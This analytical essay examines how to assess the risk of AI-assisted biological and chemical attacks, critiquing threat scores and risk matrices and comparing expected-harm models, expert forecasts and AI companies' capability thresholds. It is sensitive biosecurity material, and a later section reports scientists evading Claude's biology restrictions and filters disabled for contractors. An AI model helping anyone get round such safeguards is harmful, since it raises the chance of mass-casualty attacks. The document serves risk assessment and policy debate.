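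Their more damaging point is that the formula "has never been shown to produce good results", such as results better than random. They also warn against accepting the wrong kind of evidence. One evaluation of an American system for forecasting political crises found that a naive model could nearly meet the accuracy targets largely by assuming that recent conditions would continue. That model missed every new conflict by design. Similarly, a threat score that rated everyone low would be right about nearly everyone but would miss the next attacker.

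### Hubbard and Evans, and the replies from users

Hubbard and Evans's *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) belongs to the same line of criticism. Hubbard had already attacked weighted scores and risk matrices in a book. According to Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), he acknowledges that many professional standards endorse both methods and that thousands of people hold certificates in such methods, but says that the methods are flawed and that people should use them with caution. The post adds that scores and weights can be highly subjective. Certificates in a procedure are little evidence that it leads to better decisions, because they only show that people have learned it.

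People who use scores in their work value them for other reasons. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that matrices promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He adds that they keep a workshop on track and make priorities somewhat more consistent. He concedes that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

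These are real benefits, but people in a meeting would probably get them from the four headings and the written levels without adding up the ratings.

In reply to Cox, Talbot compares critical studies of matrices to laboratory tests of a drug, which don't show how people use the drug in real life. He largely accepts the critics' findings within the scope of their studies, but he objects that they examine a poorly defined matrix without the information that people would bring to it. An experienced team might notice that a total looks wrong and go back to its ratings, and no mathematical analysis of the matrix can capture that correction.

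That is fair, but poorly defined matrices are also used in practice. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. It also says that no scientific method exists for choosing the ranges, and that many practitioners copy them from company documents. If a team has to rely on its experience to spot a bad total, its assessment depends more on that experience than on the total.

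### Weights, lowest ratings and Bayesian networks

With a weighted sum, the assessor at least has to state how much each input matters. In the comparison at the start, the fanatic scores higher than the group if desire has more than a third of the total weight. Reporting that threshold would be more informative than reporting the scores of 12 and 11, because readers can then decide whether desire should have that much weight.

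Choosing the weights is the difficulty. In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, 13 experts ranked 15 criteria by importance, and the researchers averaged the ranks, which are also ordinal. The experts didn't agree on a full order, so the researchers sorted the criteria into three groups with weights of 3, 2 and 1. They then varied the weights at random, by up to a hundred to one, to see which results changed. Most agents stayed on the same side of the cut-offs, but some near the boundary crossed it. An assessor could vary the weights of the four inputs in the same way and report the share of weightings in which one actor outranks another. This would test the weights, but the numbering of the levels needs a separate check.

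Taking the lowest rating as the score avoids both problems. It has no weights, and it gives the same order under any renumbering that treats all four inputs alike. It also shows what is holding the actor back. However, it requires a 2 for desire to be comparable with a 2 for knowledge, and the written levels don't guarantee that. Changes above the minimum also don't affect the score. If a novice has almost no resources, his score stays at 1 even when AI raises his knowledge from 1 to 3, and he gets the same score as somebody with four 1s. A company that used only this rule to measure uplift would find hardly any among people working at home.

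A Bayesian network combines evidence without a score. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. For example, an arrow could run from knowledge to expectation, and the table for expectation could show how confident people become as they learn. When there is new evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

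In *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) built a network with 31 starting variables and 11 that depend on them. They estimated some of the probabilities from 287 recorded attacks and others from questionnaires given to four experts. The experts also judged which of the dependent variables influence one another, and the researchers kept a link only if its combined weight exceeded 0.85.

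For one type of organisation, the network gave a 44 per cent probability that the threat was large, 28 per cent that it was medium and 28 per cent that it was small. The single label "large" would hide that the threat was more likely to be medium or small than large. The network can also estimate the effect of defences. In the most typical scenario, an attack had a 46 per cent chance of success, which fell to 24 per cent with the strongest police prevention.

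The validation was much weaker than the design. Zhu and colleagues set every variable to its worst or best state and checked that the results were extreme, then changed variables one at a time and checked that the results moved in the right direction. They noted that all this agreed with expert judgement, but that is to be expected of a network built partly from experts' opinions. None of these checks compared the network's forecasts with attacks that the researchers had left out when building it. They also found that police prevention affects success more than the type of organisation does, but this finding is weak too, because the probabilities for success came from the experts.

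A network for biological attack would have far fewer cases to learn from and would need many numbers. If the four inputs keep their five levels and all point to a single outcome, "successful attack" or "no successful attack", the outcome's table has 625 rows, one for each profile. Adding the ratings is a way to fill in all 625 rows from a simple rule.

Reducing each input to two levels, such as adequate and inadequate for the specified attack, cuts the table to 16 rows, few enough for experts to fill in by hand. They could enter zero wherever a missing input makes success impossible, so the network would need no separate veto rule. They would also have to state probabilities that they can leave unstated when they add ratings. Most of these would be guesses, but another expert could dispute each one separately, which is hard to do with a total score of 12.

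## Rare attacks with very many deaths: what the score leaves out

Suppose two actors each have a total of 12 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One plans an attack that would kill 10 people, and the other plans one that could kill a million. Multiplying the chance of success by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, the average if the same situation occurred a great many times:

small attack: 1/10,000 × 10 = 0.001 deaths

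large attack: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths

By this measure the large attack is 100,000 times worse, yet the two actors have the same score and the same band.

Prunckun leaves harm to a later step, so its omission from the score misleads only people who stop there. Adding a fifth rating for consequence wouldn't help much. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would separate these two actors by at most four points, and an actor can gain that many just by becoming certain of success. Writing the likely number of deaths beside the score is better.

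That number should be a range, because deaths depend on much more than the actor. Walsh mentions vaccines, mask-wearing, government decisions and the weather. He also points out that a more severe illness may provoke a stronger public-health response, which would save some lives.

### How many people might attack

A threat score describes one actor at a time. Suppose an agency knows of a suspect who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack this year. There are also 10,000 people it has never heard of, each with a chance of one in a million:

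one suspect: 1/1,000 = 0.1 per cent a year

10,000 strangers: 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = about 1 per cent a year

Each of the 10,000 strangers is only a thousandth as likely to attack as the suspect, but together they are ten times as likely as he is to produce an attack. A list ranked by score would put him at the top and the strangers near the bottom. That is the right order for police, who can watch one man but not thousands of people they can't name.

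Ranking the suspect above the strangers is wrong for a company whose chatbot has millions of users. If the chatbot doubles each stranger's chance of attacking to two in a million, that might not change anyone's rating by a whole level. But the chance that one of them attacks rises from 1 to 2 per cent a year, and that increase alone is ten times the danger from the suspect.

### When one outcome outweighs all the others

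Expected deaths can also mislead, because an average doesn't show where the deaths come from. The table gives an invented set of 1,000 attacks.

| Constructed attacks | Number of attacks | Deaths in each | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 0.1% |
| Large | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Epidemic | 1 | 10 million | 10 million | 99.8% |

The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, but no attack in the table kills close to that many people. Almost all the deaths come from one attack in a thousand. Statisticians call such rare, extreme outcomes the tail of a distribution.

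Someone who estimated the average from past attacks would probably miss the rare attacks that kill very many people. The terrorism record from 1970 to 2019 contains 38 biological incidents. A random sample of 38 attacks from this table would have a 96 per cent chance of not including the epidemic. The other attacks average about 19 deaths, which is more than 500 times lower than the average for the whole table.

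No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so Righetti uses natural ones as a guide to how many people might die. Most of the distributions he compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Whether to include those extreme cases is a matter of judgement. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic of that size was far less likely than the history of natural ones implies.

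### What a quiet record can show

Fifty years without a particular kind of attack are just about consistent with a yearly chance of one in seventeen, as an earlier example showed. The calculation finds the yearly chance p that would produce fifty quiet years only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 5.8 per cent

This is why people say that such a record is consistent with a chance of up to about 6 per cent a year "at 95 per cent confidence". Dividing 3 by the number of years without an attack gives approximately this upper limit. To bring it down to 0.15 per cent, the assessor would need about 2,000 years without an attack, under constant conditions.

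Conditions have already changed, because people have had capable chatbots for only a few years. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.15 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 98.5 per cent under the lower figure and 90 per cent under the higher one, so neither expert would have much reason to change their mind. One epidemic in those ten years would be much better evidence, because it would be about six times as likely under the higher figure, but by then the assessment would have failed at its main purpose.

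The public record is also incomplete. Righetti notes that databases may leave out plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. For attempts involving one toxin in the United States, public reports imply about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him they strongly believed the true figure was above 10. If they are right, an assessor who relied on public reports would start forecasting from a rate that was too low by a factor of more than 30.

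### An attacker who adapts

Past attacks are also a poor guide because attackers respond to defences. In 2008 a committee of the United States National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment for neglecting this. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Engineers use event trees for accidents and equipment failures, but in this one experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' own decisions, treating those decisions as chance events.

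The committee argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of a terrorist's choice instead of assuming it at the start. In an invented example, past attackers chose target A four times out of five and target B otherwise. An attack would kill 100 people at A or 60 at B, so the average is 92 deaths per attack. The government then protects A so well that an attack there would kill only 10.

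| Constructed example | Deaths before protection | Deaths after protection | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep choosing A four times out of five | 92 | 20 | 72 |
| Attacker always chooses the deadlier target | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Protecting A is worthwhile in both cases, but an analyst who assumes that attackers won't change their habits overestimates the benefit by 80 per cent. An assessor can make the same mistake when scoring a threat. If an AI company improves its safeguards, an actor's knowledge rating may fall, but some actors will look for help elsewhere. The assessor should consider the actor's likely response before lowering the rating.

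*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's report, proposes three kinds of model in which the terrorist makes choices. The first converts the event tree into a decision tree by letting the terrorist pick the most damaging branch. In the second, the defender anticipates the attacker's best response, like in the models Cox recommends, and then limits the damage in an added final stage. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. The committee also recommends exercises in which people play the terrorists.

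These models assume that attackers want to do as much damage as possible. The committee cites an al-Qaeda training manual as support but accepts that other terrorists may have different priorities. The Rajneeshees, for example, wanted to keep voters at home, and such a model would have predicted a far deadlier attack. The assumption is sensible for planning defences, since an attacker with some other aim will do less harm than the plan allows for, but it overstates the danger from most actual groups.

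The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) makes almost the opposite criticism, that bioterrorism assessments had long emphasised vulnerabilities and worst cases and had usually given little or no thought to what is known about real adversaries. The four-input score does better because it starts with evidence about an actor, but its weakness is that the ratings stay the same until somebody revises them.

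The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected its faults, which also included mathematical errors. Several researchers have since tried to estimate the probability or the expected deaths directly, taking AI into account. These estimates require more numbers than a threat score does.

### Walsh's simulation

Walsh took his probabilities from OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which half the participants could use the chatbot. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the five steps of an attack. Biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10, and a 10 meant the answer included every key step.

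Walsh used the accuracy scores as a stand-in for the probability of completing each step, so that a score of 6 presumably became a 60 per cent chance. For each simulated attack, his program drew a probability for every step from the participants' scores and multiplied the five together. He ran this 10,000 times and assumed, purely for illustration, that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people:

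without a chatbot: 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 expected deaths

with a chatbot: 0.017 × 100,000 = 1,700 expected deaths

The difference of 1,200 deaths comes from a small difference in scores. If the program drew the five steps independently, these results correspond to an average of about 3.5 out of 10 on each task without the chatbot and 4.4 with it. Multiplying five slightly higher scores more than triples the result. OpenAI had found no statistically significant uplift in the same trial, and Walsh gives no margin of error for the difference in deaths.

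Treating accuracy as probability is a more serious flaw. An answer that includes nine of ten key steps might have no chance of working if the tenth is essential. A skilled person might succeed with an answer that scored 4 by filling in the gaps. Nobody has measured how these scores relate to success, so other conversions are just as defensible. For example, suppose each step's chance of success is the square of the figure Walsh used, so a score of 5 means 25 per cent instead of 50. The average scores then give 2.5 expected deaths without the chatbot and 29 with it. The totals fall by a factor of between 60 and 200, while the chatbot's effect grows from about threefold to nearly twelvefold.

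Walsh acknowledges that writing a plan and carrying it out are different abilities, and he calls the two scenarios theoretical. His figures are deaths per attempt, so they don't account for how many people would try. The method lets readers see exactly which assumptions they disagree with, but Walsh says the number of assumptions may limit its use for quantitative assessment. He says it should still be a valuable basis for discussion.

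### MOCET

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* replaces the human experts with a program, so that anyone can score a new AI model quickly. The program splits the model's instructions into steps and estimates each step's chance of success. The rest is multiplication:

MOCET score = chance that every step succeeds × average casualties in past attacks

cumulative MOCET score = MOCET score × attempts per year

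The researchers tested a small, freely available model with weakened safeguards. For one chemical weapon, the chance of success was 0.82 per cent and past attacks had caused an average of 2,315 casualties (deaths and injuries), so the score was about 19 casualties per attempt. For one biological weapon, the chance was 1.18 per cent and the average was about 50 casualties, so the score was about 0.6.

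To estimate a step's chance of success, the program finds the 20 most similar items in its reference data, which come from academic and technical test questions, and checks how well the model did on them. This is Walsh's flaw in a stronger form, because Walsh at least used experts' opinions of plans for the task in question, while MOCET relies on answers to other questions about similar subjects. The researchers say they assume correct information is enough to estimate risk, so a step counts as likely to succeed even if the user has no laboratory experience.

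Two people with doctorates rated the same instructions. They gave the chemical weapon a 0.5 per cent chance of success, close to the program's figure, and the biological weapon 16.5 per cent, 14 times the program's figure. The researchers describe this comparison as indirect support for the method, which seems too favourable. They also recommend treating the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, correct to within a factor of about ten. If the human raters were right, the biological score is less accurate than that.

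The paper also claims that errors of about 10 per cent in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1 per cent. But the calculation behind this claim assumes that the errors cancel out, with some probabilities too high and others too low. If every probability in a ten-step plan is 10 per cent too high, the errors multiply, and the score is too high by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

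The researchers based the number of attempts on the 30 mass murders they counted in the United States in 2017. This gives a cumulative score of about 568 casualties a year for the chemical weapon and 17.5 for the biological one. Using this rate assumes that every mass murderer would choose the weapon being scored and follow the chatbot's instructions, but the evidence on desire and expectation suggests that hardly any would do so.

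MOCET's casualty estimate leaves out rare attacks with very many casualties, because it uses averages from past attacks, none of which started an epidemic. MOCET may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same AI model, which is the purpose the researchers defend most strongly. Both versions are scored with the same casualty figures and the same 30 attempts, so errors in these don't affect which version scores higher.

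### Righetti's six-parameter model

Righetti's model for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is much more careful about who might attack. It covers one to five people acting alone who cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Larger groups, states and attacks with agents that don't spread between people are all outside it, so it can't give the total risk from AI and biology. It multiplies six numbers:

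expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × yearly attempts × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

He estimates the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and other people. He does this once for the world as it is and once for a world with a hypothetical AI system. That system would enable an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to produce a virus in a laboratory, and would help people write an attack plan that judges rate as satisfactory. An arrow in the table marks an input that changes with AI.

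| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Expert opinion, research literature |
| Share of those who would also succeed in practice | 67% | 26% | 26% | Past plots, crimes, expert opinion |
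| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Past plots, other kinds of violence, expert opinion |

Righetti's summary table labels the practical success rates as the share who would be caught, but his calculation uses them as the share who succeed. For the last two inputs, he estimates a 20 per cent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

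Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15 per cent without the AI system (90 per cent range: 0.02 to 1.4 per cent) and about 1 per cent with it (0.15 to about 13 per cent). Under his estimates, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, using a standard American government figure for the value of a life.

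This model contains everything in the four-input score. Laboratory success depends mostly on knowledge, while money and practical success cover much of resources, and the number of attempts combines desire with expectation. Unlike the score, the model also includes the number of people, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

Multiplying the central figures in the table gives nearly the same yearly chance as his simulations, about 0.16 per cent without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. By this calculation, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the chance without AI, because they are the most able and, in his estimate, the most likely to try. With AI, people without one account for nearly four-fifths.

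Righetti doubles the number of attempts by people without doctorates because he reasons that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. Recalculating the table without that increase lowers the yearly chance with AI from 1.1 per cent to 0.7. Nearly half of the increase due to AI therefore comes from greater willingness to try, which a company can't measure by testing its model's knowledge of biology. In a threat score, expectation is meant to capture this effect.

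The evidence for the number of attempts is thin. Righetti found about two past cases in which someone with a science degree might plausibly have switched to causing an epidemic, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also estimated the rate of publicly known plots by Americans to assassinate a president at about 0.1 per million, and guessed that attempts to cause an epidemic might be about as frequent worldwide. His figure of 0.03 for science graduates is between the two. It's hard to say what better evidence he could have used, but readers who see "1 per cent a year" are unlikely to realise that the calculation draws partly on assassination plots.

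To estimate practical success, he also considered 23 high-value robberies, of which only five failed. To judge how long would-be attackers persist, he checked his estimates against research on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He concluded that about half of the remaining people give up with each doubling of the time required, so only about 8 per cent of those who put in one month of work would continue for a year. An AI system that cuts a two-year project to one year is little help to somebody who gives up after a month.

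The chance of an epidemic is the least transparent part of the model. Righetti gives three component probabilities of 40, 50 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 16 per cent, but he uses about 20 per cent. He says the estimate draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds details that might help an attacker. He has good reason to withhold them, but readers can't check these probabilities as they can check the number of science graduates.

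The figure of 2,000 expected deaths also leaves out part of the tail. Multiplying his 0.15 per cent by his 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, nearly twice as many. The difference arises because the 2,000 is apparently the median of the simulated results, which stays the same however large the largest results are. If the results follow the lopsided curve that his range suggests, their average would be about 8,000. A company weighing expected deaths against the benefits of its model needs the average, and would underestimate the harm about fourfold if it used the median.

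Righetti also considers an AI system that helps find more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, so a threat score would hardly change. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

### Expert forecasts

Some researchers skip the separate inputs and ask people for the final probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters in 2025 for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI systems reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists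 on a troubleshooting test.

The participants based these probabilities on their own judgement, which may include considerations that no formula can capture. But a single number doesn't show whether a participant is worried about the number of attackers, their skill or the virus. The question also covers accidents and attackers of every kind, so the 0.3 per cent isn't directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15 per cent for people acting alone.

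OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, but when Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people later that year, the median forecast was again 0.3 per cent, when it might have been expected to move towards 1.5 per cent. The panel had a different make-up and o3 may not have met all the other conditions, so this doesn't clearly contradict the earlier forecasts. It is still a reason to be careful with answers to "what if" questions, because people may react less to an event than they predicted.

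The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. A quarter gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times as high. After they learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell only to 0.2 per cent. The result had surprised most of them, so either they thought novices' laboratory skill mattered little to the total risk, or they were reluctant to revise a number they had already given.

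Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately. Their median forecast was 0.18 per cent before the result and 0.10 per cent after it. This group's forecasts may not deserve more trust than the others', because predicting how many beginners will finish a laboratory task is a different skill from predicting an epidemic, and the second skill has not yet been tested against an outcome.

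### Explicit guesses and false precision

| Method | Where the chance of success comes from | Where the number of attempts comes from | Where the number of deaths comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Experts' scores for written answers | Not estimated | An assumed 100,000 |
| *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* | An AI model's results on similar test questions | Mass murders in one year | Casualties in past attacks |
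| Righetti | Expert opinion and comparisons with other crimes | Past plots, assassination plots and expert opinion | Natural epidemics |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Forecasters' overall judgement | Forecasters' overall judgement | A threshold of 100,000 |

None of these methods has a measured probability of success for a real attack. Critics can fairly call the results falsely precise, particularly the MOCET paper's figure of 568.17 expected casualties a year. The top of Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI is about 85 times the bottom, so quoting "1.05 per cent" alone greatly overstates what is known. The National Academies committee made the same criticism of the government's 2006 assessment. It called the apparent precision of the assessment's disease-spread model illusory because the model was so detailed and the data were so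 poor.

The committee still wanted the department to use numbers. The department had published its results on a relative scale that showed which agents were worse, but not how likely an attack was or how many people might die. The committee objected that decision-makers need a rough idea of both, even if nobody can predict either exactly. A threat score has the same fault as the relative scale, because a total of 12 avoids false precision about probabilities only by leaving them out.

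People usually defend explicit guesses on the grounds that others can check them, which is true of the assumptions. A reader who doubts that AI would lead more people to attempt an attack can remove that step from Righetti's calculation and see AI's effect fall from about sevenfold to fourfold. A reader who disagrees with a total score of 12 can change a rating, but can't work out how that changes the chance of an attack.

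The defence is much weaker for the final results, since even fifty years without such an attack would barely distinguish 0.15 per cent from 1 per cent. Agreement between the estimates is also a weak check on them. Righetti used answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as evidence for several of his inputs, and chose his five forecasters from its participants. All his reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers before giving their own, which may partly explain why their medians were similar.

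Comparisons between two scenarios are more reliable than the totals. Righetti uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same number of deaths with and without the AI coaching, so neither number affects the sevenfold increase. If his estimate of 2.5 million deaths is ten times too high, both death tolls are wrong, but one is still seven times the other. An assessor who only needs to know whether a new AI system makes matters much worse therefore needs fewer guesses than one who needs to know how many people might die.

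Larger laboratory trials could improve the estimates of how many people can produce a virus. But even a perfect trial would leave us guessing how many biology specialists would want to attack and how deadly the worst epidemics could be, and Righetti attributes the width of his ranges mainly to these two inputs.

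## Using the score in a decision

Suppose a police unit has files on six groups and enough staff to look closely at two. It needs to decide which to examine first, and can do so without knowing the chance that any of them will attack. A threat score can help, provided the officers read the four ratings as well as the total. They might reasonably examine a group that scores 13 and lacks only materials before one that scores 14 but has shown little wish to hurt anyone.

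A score can also show whether the threat has changed since the last review, though a higher total doesn't always mean the actor has become more dangerous. Suppose a man scored 10 in March and 12 in September. He gained one point because a new chatbot improved his plan, and the other because an informant described something he did two years ago. The assessor should correct the March score to 11 before comparing the two, so that new information about his past isn't mistaken for a growing threat.

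Spending decisions should depend on how much each measure reduces the danger. In the earlier example, a suspect has a 0.1 per cent chance of a successful attack this year, and 10,000 strangers have a combined chance of about 1 per cent. Suppose $1 million would pay either for watching the suspect, which halves his chance, or for checks on purchases, which cut the strangers' combined chance by a fifth. Watching the suspect would lower the chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points. The checks would lower it by about 0.2 points, roughly four times as much, even though the suspect has a far higher score than any of the strangers.

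A score also can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Someone has to set a limit for that, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a total score of 12 can't be compared with such a limit. To decide whether to release an AI model, the developer also has to consider everyone who might use it and weigh the harm against the benefits.

### How AI companies decide

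AI companies don't use threat scores for these decisions. Several of them set capability thresholds instead. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains, these work as "if-then" commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must add certain safeguards. The table paraphrases the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's are from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The others are from 2025, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

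| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Doing without a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
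| OpenAI, High | Novices | Creating known threats, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a new threat, or the model doing the full technical work alone | "Highly dangerous" for the new threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

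All five concern what a model would add to someone's capability, and none rates anyone's desire. Anthropic made this explicit when it said it was protecting Claude Opus 4 more strongly because the model might help people with basic scientific training "if they were to try" to develop such weapons. That condition takes the place of the ratings for desire and expectation.

Two of the thresholds also have a fixed baseline, so small gains from one model to the next still count. The baseline for OpenAI's High level is the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

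The wording of CB-2 strongly affects which models it covers. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's admission that many models already met the "significantly help" criterion if it was read literally. Anthropic (2026) then revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". To meet it, a model now has to replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. On the constructed knowledge scale, a team of recent PhDs might already rate 4, and the revised threshold concerns whether the model could raise it to 5. Raising a weaker team from 3 to 4 would no longer count.

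In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi calls the revised threshold strictly harder to meet and the change a weakening of the policy. He is right that the threshold now requires more help, but "strictly" may go too far. The July text requires only harm comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old text required far more, so the new threshold could cover some models that the old one did not. Anthropic also had good reason to replace wording that many models already met. Still, it changed the threshold when its own models were getting close to it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was fixing the policy or weakening it.

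Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. Companies usually report the decision in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests. *Claude Fable 5*, a card from June 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic concluded that its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but objected that the decision depended too much on subjective evaluations by a few experts. A threat score also depends too much on such evaluations.

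A "High" label can also mean either that the developer found that a model meets the definition or that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a sensible precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

Crossing a threshold affects which protections Anthropic's policy calls for, but doesn't decide whether the model is released. For CB-1, the policy calls for filters that are hard to defeat and protection against theft of the model. For CB-2, it calls for protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and for advice to governments on detecting the most worrying threats. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then make the final decision, and Anthropic must explain in a published report whether the benefits justify the risks. If the argument for release relies heavily on other companies' models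 being dangerous anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve.

The policies are much vaguer about how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many of the limits used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. The grades cover only what companies have written down, so practice may be better or worse, and some policies have changed since. But a company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts can't work out that limit from a threat score.

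### Leaving intent out, and bringing it back

The companies have a good reason to ignore desire when they set thresholds. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10 million would like to start an epidemic. That makes ten people, and the company doesn't know who they are. The average user would score 1 for desire, but that score is no use for setting a threshold because the danger comes from the ten. The company may as well assume that at least one user scores 5 and ask what the model would do for that person. This approach also doesn't rely on what users say about themselves, which matters because a dangerous user can easily lie.

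This assumption is less helpful for deciding how strict the safeguards should be. If there are 10,000 such people instead of ten, the expected harm is a thousand times greater, other things being equal, but the threshold is the same. Safeguards that ignore intent also get in the way of ordinary scientists. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people who mean harm. A filter stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless questions. Even with 85 per cent fewer of these mistakes, more than 99 per cent of the blocked questions would still be harmless.

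*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity in the form for general use.

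Giving some people more access indirectly makes intent matter again, because somebody has to decide whom to trust. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Outside firms had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic admitted that many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers described in CB-1. That doesn't show that any of the 50,000 meant harm, but the company was relying on other firms' checks.

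Companies also learn something about individual users once a model is in use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Dnews' Greek-language article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins. Anthropic said all the scientists had tried to get around its restrictions, but didn't claim that any of them meant to build a weapon. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology.

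An assessor would struggle to rate these scientists' desire. People evade restrictions out of impatience as well as malice, and nothing in this account connects the five cases to a wish to hurt anybody, so the right entry is "unrated". Yet CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying they used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That phrase describes what the work might make possible, but a hurried reader could easily take it as evidence of what the scientists wanted.

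It therefore seems right to leave desire out of a capability threshold. Evidence about a particular person belongs in decisions about that person's account, where the company can ask questions and correct a mistake. For decisions about a whole model, it is more useful to know how many people would attempt misuse.

### From threshold wording to expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, includes that number. Its aim is a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check, so that companies with different wording would have to act at the same point. For each kind of attack, it uses:

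expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

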